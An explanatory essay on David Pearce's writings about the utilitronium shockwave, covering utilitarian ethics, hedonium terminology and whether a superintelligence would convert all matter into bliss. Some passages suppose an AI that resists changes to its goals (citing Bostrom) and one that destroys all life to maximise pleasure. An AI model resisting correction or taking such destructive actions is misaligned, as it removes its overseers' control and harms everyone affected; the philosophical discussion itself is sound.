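# The utilitronium shockwave in David Pearce's writings on superintelligence

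## David Pearce's ethics and the meaning of utilitronium

The utilitronium shockwave is a hypothetical event in which an advanced civilisation or a superintelligence converts all the matter it can reach into a substance that feels intense pleasure and does nothing else. David Pearce, a British philosopher and transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to redesign human nature), argues that classical utilitarians, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter, seem bound to accept that a perfectly able agent would replace everyone alive with this blissful matter. Pearce is a negative utilitarian and believes that his view avoids this conclusion.

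### Two kinds of utilitarianism

Classical utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering, counting both equally. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defined the greatest happiness as the largest possible surplus of pleasure over pain. In a passage quoted on BLTC Research's *Henry Sidgwick* page, he wrote that a pain and an equal amount of pleasure "annihilate each other for purposes of ethical calculation".

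Adding and subtracting in this way requires a single scale with a neutral point. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), called that point the "hedonistic zero, or perfectly neutral feeling". Pearce calls it hedonic zero. Experiences above it are pleasant, and those below it are unpleasant. Sidgwick also supposed that pleasures and pains bear finite ratios to each other, so that a weak pleasure that lasted long enough would equal a stronger, shorter one. On that assumption, enough pleasure could make up for any pain.

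Negative utilitarians reject that last step and hold that the right act is the one that produces the least suffering. In the lexical form of the view, happiness only breaks ties between acts that lead to equal suffering. The term "lexical" comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match.

The two theories disagree about the city in Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", whose happiness depends on the torment of one child in a basement. Suppose that 1,000 citizens enjoy 10 units of pleasure each while the child suffers 100 units. Suppose also that there are two ways to free the child. One leaves all 1,001 people with 1 unit of pleasure each, and the other leaves them with 2 units each.

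| Option | Pleasure | Suffering | Pleasure minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the child in the basement | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Free the child, everyone at 1 | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001 |
| Free the child, everyone at 2 | 2,002 | 0 | 2,002 |

A classical utilitarian would keep the child in the basement, while a negative utilitarian would free the child even if the city held a billion people. The two ways of freeing the child involve equal suffering, so the lexical negative utilitarian chooses the one with more happiness, which leaves everyone at 2.

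On intermediate views, suffering weighs more than pleasure but doesn't take absolute priority. If one unit of suffering weighs as much as *k* units of pleasure, the value of keeping the child is 10,000 − 100*k*, which drops below 1,001 once *k* reaches about 90. For any value of *k*, a large enough city reverses the verdict again, whereas on the lexical view no city is large enough. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-term future, proposed in 2012 to distinguish traditional from negative-leaning utilitarians by which such trade-offs they would accept, according to Simon Knutsson's critique of Shulman's essay.

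Pearce accepts no such trade. In Pearce and Joy's interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (May 2025), he says that negative utilitarians will always walk away from Omelas, even when the bargain looks very favourable. He also says he learned only from Wikipedia that he is a "lexical" negative utilitarian. The label fits him loosely, because lexical negative utilitarians use happiness to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, while Pearce says in the same answer that abolishing experience below hedonic zero is "all that ethically matters".

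Pearce also argues for happiness as a way to eliminate suffering. He counts boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret that life could be better as mild forms of suffering, so he thinks a negative utilitarian who wants to end all suffering should want a sublime future. The argument is weaker than he makes it sound, because a placid contentment free of boredom and regret would meet the same standard. If suffering is all that counts, duty ends when suffering ends, but if happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering, more bliss is still preferable after that. Which reading is right therefore affects whether Pearce's own ethic avoids endorsing the shockwave.

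### The abolitionist project and gradients of bliss

Most of Pearce's work is about a more practical goal, using biotechnology, chiefly genetic engineering, to end involuntary suffering in all sentient life. He proposed this in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) and now calls it the abolitionist project. He predicted in the book that humans would end suffering first in themselves, then in large land vertebrates, then in small animals such as rodents, and last in the oceans, where some obscure marine invertebrate would have the world's final unpleasant experience a few centuries from now. Thirty years later, Pearce told Joy that this order was still the most likely, though gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would, might reverse it.

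In his talk *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), Pearce argues for working on genes rather than on society. People tend to return to a partly heritable set-point of well-being after good and bad events, a tendency psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Pearce infers that prosperity and political reform, though welcome, cannot durably lift people above a ceiling set by their biology. He considers three technologies that might: electrodes that directly stimulate the brain's pleasure centres (wireheading), better mood drugs, and genetic changes that raise the set-point, which is the option he favours.

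He also argues in the talk that people don't have to be utilitarians to support the project. A Buddhist can support it, and so can a pluralist who values art and friendship but grants that agony takes priority while it lasts. Because he wants broad support, Pearce is wary of advertising his own ethics. He told Joy that talk of negative utilitarianism distracts from the abolitionist project "and maybe even harms it". The conversation soon turns to the world destruction argument, the objection that a negative utilitarian should approve of painlessly ending all life. Pearce denies having any such plan. But he believes that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution has made it, and he knows that saying so alienates most audiences.

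Pearce wants to replace suffering with a life of "gradients of bliss", in which minds still respond to better and worse but never fall below hedonic zero. Pain steers an animal away from damage, and pleasure steers it towards food or a mate. On Pearce's account, this steering depends on the contrast between the two states rather than their absolute position on the scale. An intelligent creature has to be, in the words of the 2007 talk, "informationally sensitive to differences".

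For example, a person's feelings might range from −5 when she burns her hand to +5 when she hears good news. Adding 50 to every value would make the burn feel like +45 and the good news like +55, and she would lose only the experiences below zero. The good news would still feel better than the burn by ten, so she could still tell which one to avoid. Her tastes could also survive the change. If she preferred Mozart to Beethoven, she still would, and she would enjoy both far more.

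Pearce's evidence comes from people whose usual mood is unusually low or high. He says that some lifelong depressives function on gradients of ill-being, and if a mind can work without ever feeling good, then good feeling is not what makes it work. He also describes hyperthymic people, whose mood varies but is always very high by ordinary standards, as energetic, productive and able to respond appropriately to events. However, he says in the same talk that prolonged low mood leads to learned helplessness, so the absolute level of mood seems to make some difference to how well a mind functions. This is compatible with his position because it favours raising the level.

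Urgency is a harder difficulty. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), a chapter on how biological humans might become superintelligent, Pearce grants that moving from happiness to greater happiness lacks the urgency of escaping from suffering. If so, it is fair to doubt that a drop in happiness from +55 to +45 would make someone pull a hand off a hot stove as fast as agony does. Pearce's fallback is to give dangerous and unpleasant jobs to prostheses and robots that detect damage without feeling anything. Studying hyperthymic people cannot resolve this doubt, because someone can have a very good mood and an ordinary capacity for pain. Pearce wants scientists to study such people for the hidden pitfalls of being innately happy.

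A wirehead's pleasure is as strong after two days as after two minutes, whatever is going on around him, so it carries no information. Pearce concludes that unvarying bliss, like unvarying despair, is inconsistent with intelligent agency. He adds that wireheads would not want to raise children, so evolution would select against them. In the 2007 talk, however, he says that one cannot rule out a far future in which machines do all the work while people enjoy some ideal state without interruption. He thought it more prudent to aim for happiness and intelligence together until the consequences were better understood.

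### Utilitronium, hedonium and orgasmium

In his 2012 chapter, Pearce describes utilitronium as relatively homogeneous matter "optimised for maximum bliss". A later excerpt, *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019), refers to both matter and energy. The shockwave would convert everything within reach into utilitronium, spreading outward at close to the speed of light. Pearce imagines von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves, carrying it across the galaxy and then to other galaxies.

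Pearce acknowledges that nobody knows what utilitronium would be. Neuroscientists have not identified the molecular signature of pure bliss, even in the small regions of the mammalian brain that generate it. The instruction to maximise bliss also gives no guidance until someone specifies how to weigh intensity against quantity, since a few planet-sized minds in sublime states might be worth more or less than the greatest possible number of tiny pleasures.

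Other writers use the word more broadly. *Utilitronium*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, defines it as relatively homogeneous matter optimised for maximum utility, where utility means whatever a given agent is trying to maximise. The word is modelled on computronium, matter optimised for computing power. For a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. According to the entry, no homogeneous arrangement of matter would be best for more complex values. Somebody who values friendship or variety, for example, would have no use for uniform utilitronium. Pearce's argument needs the narrower sense of the word, because utilitronium in the broader sense need not feel anything.

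Hedonium is a less ambiguous term for what Pearce calls utilitronium. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as matter arranged in the best way for generating pleasurable experience. Bostrom describes how an AI with pleasure as its final goal might produce it. The AI first makes computronium and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Then, to save resources, it removes every mental faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps leaving only the reward circuitry.

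Pearce argues that digital computers cannot have unified experiences at all, so on his view a galaxy of Bostrom's euphoric programs would contain no pleasure. Two people can therefore agree on the definition of hedonium but disagree about whether a particular piece of matter qualifies. Pearce also told Joy that an unfeeling superintelligence could optimise the world for hedonium, or for its painful opposite, dolorium, without understanding what it was doing.

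Orgasmium is an informal synonym. LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes hedonium, "also known as orgasmium", as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss, and as the hedonistic utilitarian's version of utilitronium. On an old discussion page archived on LessWrong, one contributor objected to equating orgasmium with utilitronium. The contributor wrote that utilitronium serves its maker's goals and need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium must itself have experiences. Vladimir Nesov, an editor of the wiki, replied in January 2011 that "bliss" or "happiness" was the right word for what orgasmium experiences, since utility is not necessarily something anyone feels.

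The origin of these words is obscure. The earliest firm date for utilitronium is 7 June 2010, when a contributor called PeerInfinity created an entry for it on the LessWrong forum's wiki. PeerInfinity noted in the revision history that the term was not on Wikipedia and was hard to find with a search engine, but that some comments on the forum mentioned the concept (LessWrong, 2010). Those comments must be older than the entry, which doesn't give their dates. The first version of the entry already listed "utilitronium shockwave" as a related topic.

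The split between the broad and narrow senses is almost as old. In an early text, PeerInfinity suggested that for a classical utilitarian, utilitronium would probably be computronium simulating minds that feel the highest possible pleasure. On the discussion page, which LessWrong has kept, another contributor replied that this sounded like "hedonistic orgasmium" and asked for a citation. PeerInfinity deleted the sentence and, on 9 June 2010, mentioned that "hedonium" and "orgasmium" both redirected to the entry.

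That remark contradicts the usual attribution. *Hedonium*, a wiki page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the term to Shulman's essay "Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?", published on 24 March 2012. The redirect is 21 months older, so someone else used the word first, though Shulman may well have made it better known. It is not known who coined hedonium, orgasmium or utilitronium.

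Pearce probably adopted a word that was already in use. His 2012 chapter puts "utilitronium shockwave" in quotation marks, and the 2019 excerpt defines utilitronium by what people generally assume it to be. He did not claim to have coined the vocabulary, but he did say that classical utilitarianism has apocalyptic implications that, to his knowledge, no one had explored in the scholarly literature.

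## Why classical utilitarianism seems to require converting all matter into bliss

Pearce makes the argument in a few sentences of *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He doesn't number his premises, but the reasoning depends on six:

1. Only felt pleasure and pain have value in themselves.
2. Value adds up, so an outcome is as good as its total pleasure minus its total suffering.
3. It does not matter whose pleasure or pain it is.
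4. Future pleasure counts as much as present pleasure.
5. An agent ought to bring about the best outcome it can.
6. An advanced agent could convert the matter within its reach into utilitronium, and no other use of that matter would contain as much pleasure.

An agent with the necessary technology therefore ought to convert everything, including every human and animal, into bliss. In Pearce's words, "the most empirically valuable outcome entails the extinction of intelligent life".

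In the 2019 excerpt, Pearce calls converting all matter into bliss a disguised implication of classical utilitarianism. The theory began as an ethic for legislators, who can change taxes and prisons but cannot redesign matter.

### A worked example

The following figures are only illustrative. In *David Pearce on Longtermism*, Pearce imagines a near-future civilisation whose experiences range from +10 to +20 on a scale of pleasure, and a far-future one whose experiences range from +90 to +100. Suppose that each has 1,000 units of matter and that a tenth of this matter has experiences. The rest makes up bodies, buildings, computers and power supplies.

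| Use of 1,000 units of matter | Units that feel | Average pleasure per unit | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-future civilisation | 100 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Far-future civilisation | 100 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Far-future civilisation, if all its matter could feel | 1,000 | 95 | 95,000 |
| Utilitronium | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

Utilitronium contains more than ten times as much pleasure as the far-future civilisation. Only 5,000 of the extra 90,500 comes from removing the dips between +90 and +100. The other 85,500 comes from giving feeling to matter that had none. A classical utilitarian would therefore think the matter in the civilisation's libraries and sense organs is better used for producing pleasure directly, and a defender of gradients of bliss can't close the gap by making the dips shallower.

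The example assumes that +100 is the maximum for both kinds of matter and that utilitronium needs no other matter to support it. If half the matter had to supply energy to the other half, the total would fall to 50,000, still about five times the civilisation's total.

### Pleasure and happy lives

If only felt pleasure and pain have value, then knowledge and friendship are valuable only for the pleasure they cause. An agent loses nothing by removing them if it can produce the same pleasure with fewer resources. People who think friendship is good in itself can reject the argument at this point.

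The EA Forum essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* makes this objection. At present, the only way to add pleasure is to improve the lives of creatures that remember and plan. With better technology, a computer could simulate the moment when a man's girlfriend accepts his proposal and run it on a loop, without simulating the rest of the relationship. The pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce might be that of a butterfly sipping nectar.

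Simulating people who keep each other company would also take more computing power. If 1,000 simulated people each kept a mental model of all the others, the computer would have to run 999,000 models. A thousand people simulated alone would need none of these models, so they might yield more pleasure for the same computing power, even if each was a little lonelier.

A utilitarian might reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require something like a life, with beliefs and plans. The essay answers that anyone reassured by this already cares about lives. It compares such a person to someone who claims that only GDP matters but would stop pursuing it if it ceased to track welfare. This is a good argument against a wavering utilitarian, but it doesn't work against someone who is content with the butterflies, a position the essay can only call absurd.

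Some people accept the conclusion. *hedonium is ai alignment*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a well-aligned AI should aim to pack positive valence as densely as possible. The post defines valence by asking which moments of your life you would choose to live again. This measure is awkward here because only someone who can remember and compare moments could answer the question.

A utilitarian could also say that pleasure counts only when it occurs within a life. The EA Forum essay accepts that this restriction would avoid the problem, but the restriction makes pleasure look less like the only good and might also exclude the pleasures of some animals.

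### Adding up intensity and quantity

Because value adds up, a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. In the example, ending the civilisation removes 9,500 units of pleasure, and the utilitronium adds more than that. Someone who cared about average pleasure rather than the total would still prefer +100 to +95 but would have no reason to spread utilitronium across the galaxy, since a single gram of it would have the same average.

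To add pleasures, the agent needs to know how many faint ones equal an intense one. Suppose the same amount of matter could make either one planet-sized mind with a pleasure of 50,000 or a million specks with a pleasure of 0.1 each. The specks have the larger total, 100,000. But Pearce notes that people may think it worse to torture one immense mind than to inflict a trillion pinpricks. By the same reasoning, they might prefer the single mind.

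Which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure depends partly on a factual question about how pleasure scales with the size of a mind. If doubling a mind's size more than doubles its pleasure, the total is greatest with a few enormous minds, but if it less than doubles the pleasure, the total is greatest with the smallest minds that can feel anything. The answer also depends on whether faint and sublime pleasures belong on one scale at all, as Sidgwick supposed. Pearce concludes that the best arrangement of matter is "very much an open question" even for a classical utilitarian.

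Whichever answer is right, the agent would use all the matter it could reach. Pearce's claim that intelligent life would end is less certain, because a planet-sized mind in a sublime state might still be able to think.

### Whose pleasure, and when

Most people dislike the idea of becoming utilitronium, and Pearce suggests that one reason is the loss of self, since the bliss would not be theirs. He replies that people rarely complain of losing their sense of identity during an orgasm, and that most would like it to last longer. The comparison is weak, because people who lose their sense of identity during an orgasm expect it to return.

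If an outcome can be good only by being good for somebody who already exists, the shockwave is a disaster, because it kills everyone and produces pleasure that belongs to none of them. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) answers that this objection relies on a common-sense belief in selves that persist over time, which he considers metaphysically doubtful. Even if he is right, a preference utilitarian, who counts satisfied preferences rather than pleasure, can object that people alive today don't want to become utilitronium.

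Classical utilitarians must also give future pleasure the same weight as present pleasure. Pearce writes in the 2012 chapter that "any rate of time-discounting indistinguishable from zero is ethically unacceptable", but he evidently means *distinguishable*. He infers that classical utilitarians should presumably already be devoting most of their time and resources to the shockwave, even if it is thousands of years away.

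If an agent instead discounted pleasure by 1 per cent a year, pleasure 1,000 years from now would count for about 1/21,000 as much as pleasure today, so hardly anyone would have reason to work towards a distant shockwave. A superintelligence that already had the technology would still convert nearby matter, because the benefit would begin at once. Discounting would mainly relieve the present generation of the duty to prepare and leave distant galaxies unconverted.

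Finally, classical utilitarianism defines the right act as the one that produces the greatest total happiness, so a classical utilitarian who thinks a universe of utilitronium would be the best available outcome can't refuse to create it. Other moral theories don't always require people to bring about the best outcome. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill for the sake of greater total happiness, or who thinks people only have to do enough good, can agree that a universe of utilitronium would be best and still refuse to create it.

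### Whether utilitronium could exist

Classical utilitarianism can't require anyone to convert matter they can't reach, but limits on space travel do little to weaken the duty to convert the rest. Pearce thinks the accelerating expansion of the universe probably puts everything beyond our local supercluster of galaxies out of reach, though he adds that cosmology is in flux. In his essay on longtermism, he also raises the possibility that other solar systems are too distant for living travellers. Even then, unfeeling probes could make the journey, and an agent confined to one solar system would still have to convert the matter there.

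A more serious doubt is whether any simple, repetitive system could be blissful. Stuart Armstrong, in *Hedonium's Semantic Problem* (2015), imagines a program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" to its maximum and endlessly repeats that it is happy. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program's output would mean that it was suffering, so the label can't be what makes the program happy.

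Armstrong argues that a program's symbols mean something only if they correspond to a world, for example by helping the program make successful predictions. An agent that expects to become happier must be capable of surprise, whereas a program that repeats one identical run is either always right or always wrong. A designer who added enough memory and interaction to make the happiness genuine would end up with a population of very happy agents. Armstrong says he probably wouldn't object to that, but he doubts "hedonium" is the best name for it.

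This objection is strongest if happiness consists in manipulating symbols. Pearce treats bliss as a physical state that certain brain tissue produces, and an electrode in the right place can apparently cause pleasure without giving anyone new beliefs. Even if Armstrong is right, the agent could respond by making the smallest minds that count as happy. The universe would then contain less pleasure than the simplest version of the argument implies, but existing life would be no safer.

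Pearce himself wondered in 2020 whether the idea of uniform utilitronium was "ill-conceived", and suggested that the utilitarian calculation might favour using utilitronium to fuel the reward pathways of living minds for the foreseeable future. His theory of consciousness gives him a reason for doubt. He believes that matter is made of experience at the most basic level, but that scraps of experience form a mind only when something joins them into a unified whole, a process philosophers call phenomenal binding. Pearce told Joy that without binding there is no mind and no pleasure or pain.

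If that is correct, uniform matter might feel nothing, because a unified mind presumably needs some internal structure. Pearce also told Joy that minds capable of pleasure and pain probably require carbon and liquid water. Most ordinary matter in the universe is hydrogen and helium, so an agent would have to turn much of it into heavier elements before that matter could feel anything. On Pearce's own theory, utilitronium might be more varied and much scarcer than his definition suggests.

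### Two routes to an agent that would do it

An obligation to convert all matter into bliss has no effect unless some agent acts on it. That agent might be a machine programmed to maximise pleasure, or a superintelligence that discovers for itself that bliss is objectively valuable.

The programmers could cause a shockwave without intending one. Pearce imagines them giving the machine a goal as benign as "Minimise suffering, maximise happiness!" and getting a result they would find repugnant, at least until the machine converted them too. They might also be unable to change the machine's goal afterwards. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any intelligent agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

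The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more cautious instruction, that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Pearce suggests that if pleasure is what people are really after, their extrapolated wish might still be to become utilitronium. This depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that pleasure and pain motivate every choice. In his 2012 chapter, Pearce calls that theory simplistic as it stands, but he expects a weaker version to matter for the future.

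The route through discovery relies on what Pearce calls full-spectrum superintelligence, a conscious superintelligence that understands every first-person perspective as well as every formal fact. He argues that an agent that doesn't know what agony is like is missing knowledge of a real feature of the world, just as it would be if it didn't know the second law of thermodynamics. In his view, knowing what agony is like includes knowing that it matters. A person whose hand is in a fire doesn't have to work out whether pain is bad, because the experience includes the sense that it ought to stop.

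Pearce is a moral realist, meaning he thinks some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes about them. He calls the pleasure-pain axis the world's inbuilt measure of value. He compares a full-spectrum superintelligence to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who may feel pain when they see someone else get hurt. A mind that felt everyone's pain as its own would have the same reason to relieve all of it. "Conceivably at least", he writes, such a mind must eventually do what classical utilitarianism dictates and launch a utilitronium shockwave.

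This argument has a gap. The pain of a hand in a fire gives us a reason to end suffering, but not obviously a reason to fill empty space with pleasure. Pearce grants that greater happiness lacks the urgency of escaping pain, so a superintelligence that based its ethics on the experience of pain might stop once nobody was suffering. Stopping there would be closer to Pearce's own ethic than to classical utilitarianism.

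The idea that a superintelligence would discover objective value also conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's formulation, this is the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, at least in principle, on what its final goal might be. On this view, a superintelligence might devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. Pearce told Joy that his belief in objective value "runs counter to the orthogonality thesis", and in 2020 he attributed the thesis to the assumption that value judgements are neither true nor false.

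Bostrom's version does not need that assumption. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows that some moral facts may motivate anyone who fully understands them, but says an agent could plan very well without the faculty needed to understand them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly.

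Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "intelligence". Bostrom would not call a brilliant planner unintelligent for failing to grasp why agony matters, but Pearce would not call it a full-spectrum superintelligence. They could still disagree about whether a mind that fully understood suffering would have to care about it. Pearce thinks it would, and says that sociopaths who know their victims are suffering don't represent that suffering adequately. This argument comes close to making concern for others part of the definition of understanding them.

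### Digital zombies

Pearce calls digital computers "zombies", meaning they process information without unified experience. He asked Joy to imagine replacing every 1 and 0 in a computer with a speck of experience and then running the same program. He argues that the specks would remain separate however fast or complex the program was, just as the population of China would not become a single mind if everyone held hands. He thinks brains bind experiences into a single mind through quantum coherence, in which many parts of a physical system share a single state.

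Pearce acknowledges that this view is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that heat destroys such states in the brain within about a ten-trillionth of a second, which seems too short for them to do useful work. Pearce replies that a conscious mind may be a rapid succession of states that brief, and he hopes that experiments will eventually settle this. He told Joy that recent progress in AI surprised him but did not persuade him that computers can feel. If he is wrong, digital hedonium may be possible, and it would probably be much easier to copy than living tissue.

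A zombie could still carry out a shockwave, because a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything. It needs only a rule that scores some outcomes higher than others. Pearce's zombie is a clear example of orthogonality, since programmers could direct its great power to achieve goals toward either of two opposite aims, making utilitronium or making dolorium.

It is harder to see how the zombie could determine what to build. Pearce insists that unfeeling machines cannot investigate what experiences are like, so conscious researchers would first have to identify the physical signature of bliss and specify it correctly. If they made a mistake, the machine might fill the universe with matter that felt nothing or suffered, and would have no way to detect the error.

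### Why the shockwave is not wireheading

Pearce distinguishes a utilitronium shockwave from wireheading, in which a machine or a person stimulates its own reward system. A wirehead wants only its own reward; as he puts it, "a junkie isn't driven to turn the rest of the world into junkies". Wireheading might therefore stop a superintelligence from doing anything further, whereas a shockwave would require a civilisation that could carry out a plan across galaxies.

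Pearce also expects selection pressure to work against superintelligences that turn inwards, as it does against wireheads, so they will not be the ones to spread across the galaxy. Selection might hinder the shockwave too. A probe that used all its resources to copy itself would spread faster than one that stopped to make bliss, so the designers would have to prevent their probes from mutating.

The agent behind a shockwave must also stay alert and intelligent until the conversion is almost complete, which uniform bliss would make impossible. It would then be obliged to convert itself. In 2020 Pearce observed that a shockwave would presumably eliminate any intelligence not needed to spread it, and that a utilitarian superintelligence therefore seems "ultimately self-subverting".

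## Whether Pearce treats the shockwave as a refutation, a goal or a danger

A reductio ad absurdum refutes a claim by deriving an absurd result from it. Critics of classical utilitarianism can build one from the shockwave:

1. If classical utilitarianism is true, any agent that can launch a utilitronium shockwave ought to do so.
2. It is absurd to suppose that anyone ought to launch one.
3. Classical utilitarianism is therefore false.

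Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. In mathematics, a reductio ad absurdum ends in a contradiction, which nobody can accept. The shockwave conflicts only with a moral conviction, so a classical utilitarian can keep the theory and give up the conviction.

Whether to reject the theory or accept the shockwave depends on whether one is more confident in the theory or in the belief that nobody ought to launch a shockwave. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the theory requires a shockwave and 95 per cent sure that nobody ought to launch one. The theory can be true only if she is wrong about at least one of these, so she can give it a probability of at most 15 per cent. Someone who is instead 80 per cent sure of the theory, and 90 per cent sure that it requires a shockwave, must think it at least 70 per cent likely that a capable agent ought to launch one.

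### What Pearce wrote, and when

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce attributes the reductio to "anti-utilitarians" and "critics", who would say that ending life in "a perpetual cosmic orgasm" reduces utilitarianism to absurdity. He does not adopt the argument himself. He asks, "But will posthuman superintelligence respect human conceptions of absurdity?" and leaves the question open.

Even if a superintelligence disregarded human conceptions of absurdity, that alone would do little to support classical utilitarianism, because a paperclip maximiser would disregard them too. But Pearce believes that a full-spectrum superintelligence would grasp moral facts that humans miss, so he would take its disagreement as evidence that humans were wrong. He also suggests in the chapter that "human-friendly superintelligence" may one day sound as bad as "Aryan-friendly superintelligence", given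 how humans treat animals that are as sentient as toddlers. Even so, he writes that the shockwave seems out of place in any list of benign outcomes.

Pearce's moral realism makes it hard for him to call the shockwave worthless. In *David Pearce on Hedonic Moral Realism*, a page on LessWrong, he says that states such as bliss and agony are "intrinsically normative", meaning that they are in themselves reasons for action. On that view, a universe of utilitronium would contain a great deal of value. Pearce rejects classical utilitarianism for a different reason. He won't trade one child's torment for a city's joy, and he could hold that view even if utilitronium were impossible.

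Pearce was already asking around 2011 whether the shockwave was a danger or a goal. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, an undated talk that cites a paper from January 2011, he wonders whether a "hug" from a benevolent superintelligence with a classical utilitarian ethic might turn us into utilitronium. He also includes a shockwave among the kinds of well-being that an advanced civilisation might pursue.

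Pearce came closest to using the shockwave as a refutation in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, Pearce answered that it is the thoroughgoing classical utilitarian who must convert Ord and human civilisation into utilitronium. An online bibliography lists the collection as *Social Media Pre-2014* (2013) and dates the posts to 2012 and 2013. If the reply succeeds, it shows that classical utilitarianism faces the same kind of objection as negative utilitarianism, though a critic could still reject both theories.

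Pearce is most sympathetic to the idea in his essay on utilitronium shockwaves and gradients of bliss. He asks whether, if such heavenly bliss is feasible, it is "really so outrageous" to see the history of life as stepping stones towards it. The blog Qualia Computing published this excerpt in March 2019 without dating the original essay. Pearce was writing about the same subject in 2012 and 2013, so the essay may be several years older than the excerpt. The 2019 date is therefore not evidence that he was sympathetic then and became alarmed later.

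The excerpt also contains most of his later warning. Pearce asks whether negative or classical utilitarianism is the greater threat to intelligent life and suggests that people may have the answer "back-to-front". He adds that the prospect of utilitronium can motivate only "a rare kind of hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity. He says that for the foreseeable future, even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of bliss.

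Pearce gives his bluntest warning about the shockwave in *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*, a talk at the Sentient Futures Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026. On one slide, he calls a classical utilitarian superintelligence "a potential X risk", short for existential risk, because it might engineer "an apocalyptic hedonium shockwave". He also includes a superintelligence that shared his own abolitionist aims among the things that could go wrong. In his 2025 interview with Joy on HedWeb, he had called negative utilitarianism "less of a potential x-risk than its classical cousin".

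The change in tone probably reflects the audience more than a change of mind. In an essay on the philosophy of value, Pearce could ask whether cosmic bliss would be so bad, while a talk on avoiding catastrophes called for warnings and safeguards. The slides are too brief to show whether he still has any sympathy for the idea. His account of the danger did change, however. The essay described a duty to work towards something perhaps "centuries or millennia distant", but by 2026 he was asking people to protect sentient life in law and in code.

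If an existential risk is a threat to the survival of intelligent life, the shockwave is one by definition. A classical utilitarian could accept that label and still think the shockwave is the best outcome available, so calling it an existential risk does not amount to calling it absurd.

### Loss of self

Pearce thinks people dislike utilitronium partly because it involves a loss of self. A person whose hedonic set-point rises keeps most of her memories, values and preferences, whereas undifferentiated bliss made from her atoms would keep none of them. If the dislike rests on a false belief in lasting selves, it is poor evidence for the reductio's premise that the shockwave is absurd.

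In the talk from around 2011, Pearce compares posthumans who might "uplift" humans into something better to adults who educate babies. Adults aim to replace babies with adults, yet nobody calls them baby-killers. The analogy suits gradients of bliss much better than utilitronium, because a child who grows up gains abilities and some memories, while a person who becomes utilitronium loses all her abilities and memories.

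Doubts about the self don't remove this difference. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) Pearce cites in the talk, argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory and intention, and that it comes in degrees. Someone who accepts this can deny that an enduring self exists and still object that utilitronium preserves nothing of what matters. To answer that objection, Pearce would have to say that psychological connection doesn't matter either. But then gradients of bliss would lose an advantage he claims for them, which is that they let people remain themselves. Pearce sees the difficulty and leaves open both whether the self would survive a raised set-point and whether its survival matters.

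Fear of losing oneself also can't fully explain why people object to the shockwave. Most people would object to converting somebody else's children, or a happy civilisation in another galaxy, even though their own survival would not be at stake.

Pearce also doubts that people can judge a pleasure they have never felt. He quotes a "wise junkie" who advised against trying heroin because it was too good, and says that next to pure hedonium, heroin would be less fun than aspirin. "Unlike the rueful junkie, we would never live to regret it," Pearce writes. That is true, but it doesn't show that the choice would be good, because someone who dies painlessly doesn't live to regret it either.

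### Sparing the inhabited region

In the 2019 excerpt, Pearce describes a compromise in which the shockwave would start outside the biosphere, or outside whatever region posthumans occupied, and convert everything else within the cosmological horizon. A "negligible island (or archipelago)" of minds would keep living on gradients of bliss. Pearce calls the plan theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective.

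Pearce says most objectors would probably not care if a lifeless rock on the far side of the moon became utilitronium. This suggests that they object to losing lives rather than to utilitronium itself. They might still care about losing every other galaxy, since their descendants might have settled some of them and others might already have inhabitants. Pearce's proposal to let the shockwave fill almost the entire observable universe is also evidence that he does not consider it absurd.

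Bostrom considers a similar bargain in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If morality required turning everything into hedonium, he would be inclined to set aside a preserve, such as the Milky Way, and convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies. He accepts that this means not always putting morality first.

Shulman and Bostrom's paper "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" concerns "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do. These minds might think and have projects, so they need not be utilitronium. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the paper describes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent.

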